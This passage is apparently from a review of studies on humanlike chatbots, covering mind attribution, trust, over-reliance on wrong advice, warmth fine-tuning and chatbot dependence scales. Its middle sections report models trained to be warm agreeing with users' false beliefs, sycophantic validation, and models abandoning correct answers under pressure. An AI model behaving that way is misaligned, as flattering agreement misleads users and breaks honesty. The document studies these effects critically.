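Colombatto and colleagues didn't assign anyone a belief about ChatGPT, so the link between perceived intelligence and switching may not be causal. Following the advice could have made people see ChatGPT as more intelligent, but those who gave their ratings first rated its intelligence about as highly as those who gave them afterwards. A common cause is harder to rule out. Someone who has had good results from ChatGPT at work might both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice.

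It is also unclear whether this link supports the prediction about minds. The intelligence items included "knowing" and "memory", and someone who thinks ChatGPT knows a lot will naturally take its advice on facts, just as they would trust a calculator they thought accurate. Weidinger and colleagues predicted more specifically that humanlike language leads people to overestimate a chatbot. A high intelligence rating may reflect that mistake or a fair judgement of competence.

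The closest thing to a replication is an exploratory analysis by Chen and colleagues. Participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, which matches the population study's result for intelligence. Attributing emotional capacities had no significant link with agreement, so the analysis doesn't confirm that seeing feelings in a chatbot makes people follow it less.

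Their companion video raised perceived capacities but not agreement with Theta. This makes a large causal effect unlikely, but the experiment couldn't have detected an effect as small as the correlation implies. Each extra point of perceived cognitive capacity, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement, and the video raised these ratings by only about half a point. If the whole correlation were causal, the video should have raised agreement by about 1.5 percentage points.

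Mizrak and colleagues asked participants how well the AI seemed to understand people, which is a different part of mind attribution. Participants who rated this understanding higher also thought the AI's information more reliable. Once the analysis accounted for such judgements, perceived social understanding was not significantly linked to following wrong advice. This fits the idea that people follow a chatbot when they think it competent, but participants answered these questions after the task, so the study can't establish cause and effect.

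### Would people be more careful if it mattered?

In the population study, participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. People might check advice more carefully when money or health depends on it.

Shaw and Nave tested this with logic puzzles and a real chatbot, GPT-4o, which they had secretly instructed to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. In their first experiment, people who could use the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They then gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

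The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because participants didn't first answer on their own. The puzzles are designed to have a tempting wrong answer, which the chatbot gave when it was faulty, so some people would have made the same mistake alone. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% right, while those who could consult it got 31.5% right on the puzzles where it was faulty. That drop of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm. On the puzzles where the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%, so the gain per puzzle was larger than the loss on the faulty ones.

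In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 58% of the time, against 80% for people given neither payment nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92% against 88%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

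Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of putting money at stake without giving feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Without money at stake, people with access to AI advice got 9% right, compared with 28% for those without it. People with access were also far more confident and hardly ever said they didn't know.

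Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When the researchers reminded them of these stakes before every question, those with access to the AI asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. That was still well below the 27% accuracy of people who had the same money at stake but no AI. The 60 cents at stake was more than the 30 pence that participants received for taking part, but it was still a small sum, so we can't infer from this how people would treat advice about a tumour or a mortgage.

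Neither study measured mind attribution, so they can't show whether seeing a mind in the chatbot matters more or less when people have something to lose. They do show that people can over-rely on a chatbot that has no elaborate persona. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants never learned the model's name, and most of them just had a button that produced an answer. Trust is a better-supported explanation. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

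### Beyond facts, and beyond 2024

Questions about country populations are a poor test of how much people rely on a chatbot's advice about personal matters. Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot's supposed capacity for emotion may matter more when people ask about a relationship or their mental health. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner, for example, might take advice more seriously from a chatbot that seems to know what heartbreak is like. The 2021 prediction mentioned people who want psychotherapy, but none of these experiments tested that kind of reliance. Such reliance is also harder to measure, because there is often no right answer to compare with the advice.

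The findings also depend on what people thought of ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, and those views can change. In a survey the year before that used the same question, 33% of respondents gave ChatGPT the lowest possible score for consciousness, compared with 43% in the population study. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the two samples differed. Chen and colleagues found that ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell between November 2024 and August 2025, while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed, though they selected their two samples in slightly different ways.

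Participants in the population study also never had a conversation. They saw only the name of a country, without explanation or reassurance. In ordinary use, a chatbot can defend a wrong answer at length, and someone who sees a mind in it might find that defence harder to resist than an unexplained answer.

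## Does a more humanlike chatbot win more trust and reliance?

Colombatto and colleagues measured what people already believed about ChatGPT. Researchers can also randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in name, tone and warmth, which are features a company controls. If seeing a mind in a chatbot increases trust and reliance, people should trust a more humanlike chatbot more and follow its wrong advice more often.

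### A trust game in six countries

The largest experiment is the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, which included 400 people each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers told participants they were talking to an AI and randomly assigned them to one of four versions of GPT-4o.

The versions combined two factors, each set high or low. The first was how humanlike the chatbot's appearance and delivery were. At the high setting, it had a human emoji, a name ("Alex" in English), an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. At the low setting, it had a robot emoji and a quick, uniform, neutral delivery. The second factor was sociability. The more sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one kept mainly to facts and the task.

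The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher than the plainest one for human likeness, but not significantly higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness. Humanlike appearance and delivery alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18, so the combined effect seems to be the sum of the two. The combined effect was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although the paper describes the increase as reliable across all the sampled countries.

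After the conversation, participants played a trust game, a standard task in experimental economics. Each player received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to give back. If a player sends *x* points and gets *y* back:

*Final points* = 100 − *x* + *y*

Suppose Mei sends 60 of her 100 points, so the AI receives 180. She finishes with 130 if it returns half of them and 40 if it returns nothing. The number she sends therefore shows how well she expects the AI to treat her when she has something to lose.

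People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.002). They also didn't report significantly more trust in the most humanlike version.

A non-significant difference may only mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also tested whether the data ruled out any effect big enough to matter. These equivalence tests set the smallest effect of interest at a *d* of 0.20, and the data ruled out a difference of at least that size, in either direction, between every pair of versions. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the most and least humanlike versions runs from about −0.11 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the design had little or no average effect on how much people entrusted to the AI.

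People did engage more with the most humanlike version (*d* = 0.25). The paper describes this as more messages in its text but as longer messages in its chart. The sociable chatbot asked more questions, which people tend to answer, so the extra engagement needn't mean that they felt closer to it. But companies may want that engagement anyway. In the researchers' first study, 76% of participants said they would prefer a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used.

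### Why the Brazilian and Japanese results are exploratory

Opposite effects in different countries could average out to zero. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more eager to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a potential friend, and it raised their self-reported trust. In Japan, people who got the humanlike appearance without the warmth gave lower ratings on all three. According to the paper's abstract, such differences show that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture.

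That conclusion is premature. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect a *d* of 0.40 but not the smaller effects that are more likely. The researchers also made 108 comparisons (three versions against the plainest one, on six outcomes, in six countries), and about five would be significant by chance if the design had no effect anywhere. To show that Brazil and Germany differ, they would need to test the difference directly, because a significant result in Brazil and a non-significant one in Germany don't establish it.

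Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory and say they don't support definitive conclusions about any country. They had written an analysis plan, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering it before they collected the data. The Brazilian result is worth testing again with a larger sample, since a company that relied on the global average could miss a real effect in Brazil.

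### No wrong advice to follow

The researchers conclude that in everyday conversations, humanlike design "did not produce the hypothesized harms of over-trust". Their results are evidence against the idea that a name, emojis and a friendly manner make people trust a chatbot more in general. But participants chatted about non-sensitive topics, such as food, and were given no wrong advice to follow, so the study measured trust but not over-reliance. A person who refuses to bet on an AI's generosity might still believe what it tells them about mixing two medicines.

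The researchers told players that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, which may also have hidden an effect. An AI with that aim would return nothing, so players who believed this had a reason to send nothing, however pleasant the conversation had been.

The null result is also weak evidence on whether seeing a mind in a chatbot increases trust. Participants didn't see the humanlike version as significantly more conscious or intelligent than the plain one, so if trust depends on those beliefs, there was no reason for it to rise. The researchers favour a similar explanation, that people trust an AI when they think it is competent and shares their goals, and that the design changed neither judgement. They acknowledge that the result may not hold for medical or financial advice, or for someone seeking comfort in a crisis.

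### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested that explanation better by varying competence as well as warmth. Their data came from 115 people in a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area, whose average age was 21. Each had 18 interactions with Google's Gemini 2.0, for a total of more than 2,000.

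For 58 participants, the researchers prompted the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they did the same with affective empathy (seeming to share someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand what is going on in someone's mind). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two interactions. The table shows how much the average rating changed when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

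| Trait | Human likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Friendliness mainly affected how human the chatbot seemed, while competence mainly affected how much people trusted it. Affective empathy, the trait closest to having feelings, made the chatbot seem more human but didn't make people trust it more. That fits poorly with the prediction but is consistent with the population study, in which people who saw more experience in ChatGPT were no more likely to take its advice.

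The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret because the prompts meant to increase it raised perceived competence more (by 0.80 points) than perceived cognitive empathy (by 0.31). The gain in trust may therefore be another effect of the chatbot seeming more competent.

Warmth increased trust here, unlike in the six-country study, but almost all of the increase came between minimal and medium warmth, with no significant gain from medium to maximal. GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even the plainest version in the six-country study may have been friendly enough not to lose people's trust. Kadambi and colleagues' participants also encountered all nine combinations of traits, which would have made a cold chatbot stand out. Together, the two studies suggest that trust depends more on avoiding an unfriendly manner than on adding extra friendliness.

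The researchers also randomly assigned each person a topic. Those who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot as more humanlike than those who discussed biology or American history (4.09 against 3.32 in the warmth and competence group, and 3.92 against 3.24 in the empathy group). In the warmth and competence group, they also felt closer to it (2.51 against 1.68). Trust did not differ significantly by topic in either group.

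Ratings were higher for personal topics overall, but these comparisons don't show that warmth mattered more when the subject was a relationship. They therefore don't support the abstract's claim that personal topics "amplified" the effects of warmth and empathy. With only about 29 people per type of topic in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in trust.

Like the trust game, the ratings can't reveal over-reliance. It is sensible to trust a chatbot more when it gives better answers.

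### Friendly wrong answers

To test whether warmth makes people accept a chatbot's mistakes, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4.1, which was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants earned 10 pence for each right answer and could look things up online, while a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

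Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and half got a warm one that gave the same answers in a friendlier style. The warm chatbot began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the subject further.

The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (*p* = 0.030), with a roughly calculated 95% interval of about 1.1 to 3.9. The odds of agreeing with a right answer were about 1.9 times as high (*p* = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth contributes to over-reliance, and they stress that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong. But the two estimates are almost identical, and their *p*-values fall just on either side of the conventional threshold. Warmth more likely made people somewhat readier to agree with anything the chatbot told them, if it had an effect at all.

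In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and response bias is how readily they accept answers, right or wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a quiz experiment on chatbot politeness that measures the two separately. Yazan and colleagues' figures seem to show a change in response bias rather than sensitivity. Such a change is harmful when the chatbot is often wrong but helpful when it is usually right.

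Warmth also had no significant effect on accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Participants can agree with a wrong chatbot more often without becoming less accurate, because each question had four options. Someone who would have chosen a different wrong option might choose the chatbot's instead.

The adjusted figures may not capture the whole effect of warmth, because the analysis adjusted for participants' confidence and for how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answer, so its warmth could have changed them.

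Participants' habits mattered more than the chatbot's style in whether they checked its answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and warmth made no significant difference to checking. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them gave it as a reason to trust the chatbot less. One of the four said it was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

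Earlier studies of warmth also conflict. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though it gave worse advice. The second result is closer to the harm researchers predicted, because money depended on the advice. In the five-day trial described earlier, personalisation, which also makes a chatbot seem friendlier, did not lead people to accept more impossible suggestions.

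Other humanlike cues, such as admitting uncertainty, may reduce reliance. Chen and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied less on an AI that expressed uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, a search tool expressed doubt about its medical answers, either in the first person or impersonally. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people who searched the web agreed with the AI less blindly and did better, but people with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

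When a chatbot admits doubt, users learn something about whether its answer is right, which they can't learn from a name or an emoji. That may be why admitting doubt affects reliance, even though saying "I" did not by itself make a system seem more human overall in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues mentioned earlier. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues raise the possibility that voice has a stronger effect than any wording, but they tested only text.

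### When warmth changes the answers

All of these experiments looked for a change in the user. Humanlike design could also do harm by changing what the chatbot says. The number of mistakes that people act on depends on two quantities:

*Mistakes followed* = wrong answers given × share of wrong answers that people follow

If training a chatbot to be friendlier also makes it less accurate, its users can make more mistakes without trusting it more. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong and its users follow 60% of the wrong answers, so they make 12 mistakes. After the training, it gets 27 wrong, and users who still follow 60% of the wrong answers make about 16 mistakes. If it still got only 20 wrong, they would have to follow 81% of the wrong answers to make as many mistakes. The extra mistakes caused by lower accuracy don't depend on anyone seeing a mind in the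 chatbot, and an experiment that keeps the answers the same, as Yazan and colleagues' did, cannot detect them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models (trained the finished models further) on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, and all are now well behind the best available.

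The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are above that average.

The gap widened to 11 points when the user's message contained a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. If people who treat a chatbot as a friend write more messages like this, they will get more wrong answers from it.

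Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so a model trained on human writing may have learned that warmth and agreement go together. The people who rate answers during training may also have rewarded warmth over correctness.

### Was it the warmth or the extra training?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one drop in the smallest model. This is fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning did not cause general damage, although the researchers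 acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They point out that the original study did not train a model on the same conversations with their tone unchanged, as a neutral comparison. They added this comparison, using 15,870 conversations and three models. The table averages the three models' scores on three of the four tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

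| Test | Before | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |

Scores fell by about as much without any added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the single-question tests. But they trained the neutral models on ChatGPT's original replies and the warm ones on rewritten replies, which weakens the comparison because the rewritten replies may have been better in other ways. They also used about ten times as many conversations, so the retraining itself could have lowered scores enough to hide a smaller drop caused by warmth.

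Two of their other results suggest such a drawback. In a second round, they trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. The replies were either all warm or in a tone suited to the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the all-warm version was less honest in all three models, scoring 27% against 42%, 22% against 51% and 55% against 62%. The questions were the same for both versions, so a mismatch with the tests can't explain the difference.

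They also tried prompting models to be warm, without retraining them. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and might have marked correct but chatty answers as wrong. When told to be warm only on emotional matters, the model got its best trivia score of any prompt. The effect also varied between models and tasks. Telling a small Llama model to be warm in every reply raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score.

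Shi and colleagues' data can't show whether warmth makes models more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users regardless of the facts. Before retraining, all three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time on the study's test, so the rate could hardly increase. It is unclear how much of Ibrahim and colleagues' 7.4 points is due to warmth, but a uniformly warm style seems to make some models less accurate or honest.

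### Agreement in personal matters

These tests used questions with known answers, whereas people who confide in a chatbot often want a judgement about their own conduct. Cheng and others studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Science*, 2026; summarised in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026). Replies that validated the user changed how people judged responsibility and whether they intended to repair the situation, yet participants preferred those replies. A company that trains its chatbot on users' preferences could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality in 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable.

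Tests that ask single questions may also understate the problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations and found that 94% of the sycophantic failures it recorded came after the first reply. Telling the models to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then withheld deserved validation more often, and about half of these new failures were severe. Removing warmth everywhere would replace one kind of bad advice with another. Shi and colleagues got better results by matching the tone to the subject, though a frightened person asking a medical question needs a reply that is both kind and correct.

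## Unhealthy relationships: attachment, dependence and addiction told apart

The last part of the prediction is that people who see a mind in a chatbot will form unhealthy attachments to it. Researchers have to say what would make an attachment unhealthy, because it can't be wrong the way an answer can. They often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" almost interchangeably, although a person can have one without the others.

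### Bonds, needs and compulsions

*Human-AI attachment* applies the classic psychological definition of attachment, which comes from research on relationships between people, to chatbots. Under this definition, an attached person seeks out the other when upset, finds comfort in them, feels distress when separated, and is more confident exploring the rest of life because of the relationship. Most people have such bonds with parents, partners or close friends and are not generally considered ill for it.

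Some researchers think a bond with a chatbot should be called attachment only if it meets the same criteria. Many users do seek comfort from chatbots and miss them when they are gone. But there is only tentative evidence that chatbots give people the confidence to act independently, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026), an editorial on how to assess these bonds.

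Emotional dependence, in which a person needs the chatbot to cope, is narrower.

Behavioural addiction is a compulsive pattern of activity that continues despite harm, as in gambling. It doesn't require affection, since few gamblers love the slot machine. Researchers often look for six components, which Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* lists in its account of a study of 318 posts about teenagers' chatbot use:

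- conflict, or wanting to go on while feeling bad about it
- salience
- withdrawal, or feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without it
- tolerance, or needing more and more of it
- relapse after trying to stop
- mood modification, or using it to feel better

Salience usually means that an activity dominates a person's thoughts. In this study, it meant a deepening emotional attachment to chatbots in place of people, so the attachment itself counted as a symptom of addiction. Chatbot addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* notes that it does not appear in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric disorders.

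Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies, that chatbot use becomes a problem when it leads to loss of control, impairment or distress, not merely when it involves reliance, habit or attachment. Loss of control means repeatedly failing to stop or cut down when one wants to, so it doesn't apply to someone who happily chats for three hours a day. Impairment means damage to things like sleep, work or health. Distress has to be lasting and severe, because brief frustration when an app is down is normal.

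Another sign of trouble is that the chatbot replaces human company, but this is harder to judge. Lakhan points out that a chatbot may be especially valuable to someone with limited mobility or little access to support, so preferring its company is not enough to indicate a problem. The concern is people who give up human company that they value and could have. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, explain why that would be a loss even if the chatbot were pleasant company. It has no real needs, so its user misses the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them.

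No one has established how severe these problems must be, or how long they must last, before a bond counts as pathological.

### Arthur and Leila

Arthur, a hypothetical 74-year-old widower, talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every night. It comforts him when he misses his wife, and he would grieve if the company shut it down. He still plays cards with friends on Thursdays, and when his daughter visits he skips the chat without minding.

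Arthur is attached to the chatbot but not emotionally dependent on it. He can stop when he wants to, his health and sleep are fine, and he hasn't given up anyone's company. He would grieve if he lost the chatbot because he values it, but that doesn't mean anything is wrong now. Something would be wrong if he began turning down card games to stay with the chatbot, or if he couldn't sleep on nights when the app was down.

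A survey of older people in the Chinese city of Guangzhou suggests that this distinction matters. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, questioned 427 people aged 60 or over, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. After adjustment for circumstances such as health and household, users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, and 0.7 among the well connected.

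Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier, even compared with people who used AI equally often. A study that treated all companionship as dependence would have missed this contrast. The survey was done only once, so it can't show that companionship relieved anyone's loneliness or that dependence made it worse. Loneliness may instead make people more dependent.

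Leila, also invented, feels nothing for ChatGPT, but she has lost control over her use of it. She asks it about a mole on her arm, then about survival rates, then about a study it mentioned, and is still asking at three in the morning. She has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time. Her work is suffering, her boss has warned her about arriving late, and she is miserable about it all.

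Some real users describe something similar. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports an analysis of 334 Reddit posts about chatbot "addiction", which found three main patterns: emotional attachment, role-play, and a never-ending loop of questions and answers. Some posters couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. The posts can't show how common any of this is, because they come from people who chose to write about addiction.

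Leila's case is a problem for the prediction that seeing a mind in a chatbot leads to an unhealthy relationship with it. She could stay up late using ChatGPT simply because she thinks it can answer her questions, and a colder, less humanlike version might keep her up just as late.

Lakhan distinguishes needing what AI can do from needing one particular companion. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an equally capable replacement would do. Leila could switch to Gemini and carry on all night, but Arthur would not want a different companion, however well it talked. Asking this also identifies people whose dependence is only practical, such as someone with dyslexia who can't easily write to clients without a chatbot. Losing it would disrupt their work, but any good substitute would solve the problem.

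### Questionnaires that mix them up

Dagnino and colleagues sorted the 37 studies into three groups: addiction or compulsive use, excessive reliance for thinking, and emotional dependence. They then read the questionnaire items, where available, and found that many studies had defined one of these things and measured another. Of eight studies that examined emotional dependence, only three used questions mainly about the emotional relationship, while the other five used addiction scales.

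Researchers made many of the scales by taking questions about social media, smartphones or computers and replacing the name of the technology. One study of Replika included seven items from a scale for addiction to fast food. Researchers who reuse questions this way assume that a problem with chatbots resembles a problem with phones or fast food. Dagnino and colleagues point out that none of those things responds to a person's mood or simulates understanding. A scale built for them is unlikely to include questions about whether someone has come to prefer a chatbot to people.

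On one scale in their review, people answer questions about whether they find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, whether it is "like an intimate friend" and whether they always prefer it for finding information. The first question is about compulsion and the second is about a bond. The third could apply to anyone who finds ChatGPT more useful than a search engine. The answers are added into one score, so a high score might indicate any of these.

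Scales that score the parts of attachment separately are more informative. Lakhan describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. It distinguishes emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for AI. People with higher overall scores had more social anxiety but also more positive feelings and greater satisfaction with life. Loneliness was associated only with using AI in place of people. If that result holds up, the total score would be a poor way to identify people in trouble.

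### Do dependence scores mean anything?

A 2026 review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the studies had demonstrated neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 36 articles on dependence, 19 of which reported correlations from one-off surveys. Nobody had checked the dependence scales against a clinician's assessment or the account of someone who knew the user. One questionnaire classed 76% of 1,000 users as having light to moderate dependence, but without such a check we can't tell whether most of them had a problem.

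*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* rated 16 of its 22 empirical records as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* reports that people with higher dependence scores were more socially anxious and less resilient, but warns against automatically equating dependence with problematic use.

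There is also a reasonable case that the scores carry some information. Diel and colleagues found that studies using different scales repeatedly linked dependence to depression, loneliness, social anxiety and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike. These links would be hard to explain if the scores measured nothing. In a study of 3,843 adolescents surveyed twice, those with more anxiety and depression at the start tended to be more dependent on AI later, partly because they used it to escape. Early dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The study's scale was adapted from one for smartphones and was evidently good enough to show a pattern over time.

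The psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026) go further in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. They propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, partly because clinical observations suggest it may destabilise vulnerable people. Such a model could help doctors recognise someone like Leila, but a few severe cases can't validate a questionnaire that researchers give mostly to students.

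The repeated links with anxiety and depression don't show which problem the scales measure, either. Anxious or depressed people may use chatbots compulsively, rely on them for comfort or describe their own habits more harshly. The links also vary in strength. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, a study of 200 students, those who screened positive for anxiety scored only slightly higher on dependence (*d* = 0.29). The difference for depression was about as large (*d* = 0.26) but not statistically significant.

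I think the scores are useful for comparing groups, including those in a randomised trial, as long as nobody treats a high score as a diagnosis. They are much less useful for judging whether a particular person's bond is unhealthy.

### 666 companion users in China

In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who see a companion chatbot as more humanlike are also more dependent on it. They recruited 666 adults through online communities of AI companion users in China between February and April 2026. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale.

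Six statements measured perceived human likeness. Two were about appearance, one about natural expression, and three about whether the chatbot understands subtle meanings, understands emotions and seems to care. The score therefore partly measures mind attribution and partly measures how real the character looks. Six other statements measured whether talking to the chatbot satisfied basic psychological needs, such as feeling free, connected and capable.

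The last six measured what Liu and colleagues call problematic emotional dependence. The table lists them in shortened form, with answers Arthur and Leila might give.

| Statement | Arthur | Leila |
|---|---|---|
| Has tried and failed to cut down | 1 | 6 |
| Feels irritable or anxious without it | 2 | 4 |
| Finds use hard to control despite the harm | 1 | 6 |
| Feels that it really understands them | 7 | 1 |
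| Feels a special attachment and increasingly needs it to stay stable | 6 | 1 |
| Sometimes puts it before talking to people | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

They get the same score for opposite reasons. The fifth statement also covers two things at once. Arthur agrees with it because he is attached to the chatbot, although he can stay stable without it.

People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were also more dependent on it (correlation 0.56). After Liu and colleagues adjusted for loneliness and for how well the chatbot satisfied people's needs, a score one standard deviation higher on human likeness went with a score 0.39 standard deviations higher on dependence (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.45). Need satisfaction statistically accounted for a further 0.18, since people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also found it more satisfying, and those who found it more satisfying were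 more dependent.

Some of this comes from the wording of the questions. People score higher on human likeness if they agree that the chatbot understands their emotions, and higher on dependence if they agree that it really understands them as a person, which is nearly the same opinion. The need-satisfaction items overlap with dependence too, since one is about "a genuine sense of connection" and a dependence item is about a special attachment.

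Liu and colleagues found that the scales were statistically distinct by the usual threshold. This means the scales don't measure exactly the same thing, but they can still share some content. The shared wording can't explain the whole correlation, though. The researchers' model predicted answers about failed attempts to cut down (about 30% of the variation) as well as answers about being understood (28%), and failing to cut down has nothing obvious in common with human likeness.

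Liu and colleagues also treated the dependence scale's first three statements, about control, and its last three, about the relationship, as measures of two separate things. The estimated correlation between the two was 0.9998, which is strangely close to perfect. Either people like Arthur and Leila were almost absent from this sample, or the questionnaire couldn't identify them. Participants may have answered every question about the chatbot according to how strongly they felt about it overall, which would also inflate the correlation between human likeness and dependence.

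A one-off survey like this can't establish that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people dependent. Its respondents came from online communities for AI companions, so they were probably keener than most users. Yet about 73% of them used their companion on four days a week or fewer, so many of those with raised scores may not have been seriously dependent.

Loneliness mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Lonelier people were slightly more dependent (a correlation of 0.19), but this link disappeared when the analysis accounted for human likeness and need satisfaction. Liu and colleagues use "amplification" to mean that need satisfaction was more strongly related to dependence among lonely people (a standardised slope of 0.41 at high loneliness and 0.23 at low loneliness).

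That pattern came largely from 83 people who used products other than the five named in the survey. Among the 583 who used the named companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The confidence interval only just includes zero, so loneliness may still make a small difference. Liu and colleagues accept that this finding is less robust than the main correlations.

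### Other surveys, other roles for perceived minds

Liu and colleagues found that, among users in general, those who saw a chatbot as more humanlike tended to be more dependent on it. In other surveys, perceived human likeness instead strengthened the effect of a problem the person already had. Diel and colleagues describe one in which socially anxious people tended to be lonelier and to brood more, and both loneliness and brooding were associated with more problematic chatbot use. The link between social anxiety and problematic use depended on how much of a mind people saw in the chatbot.

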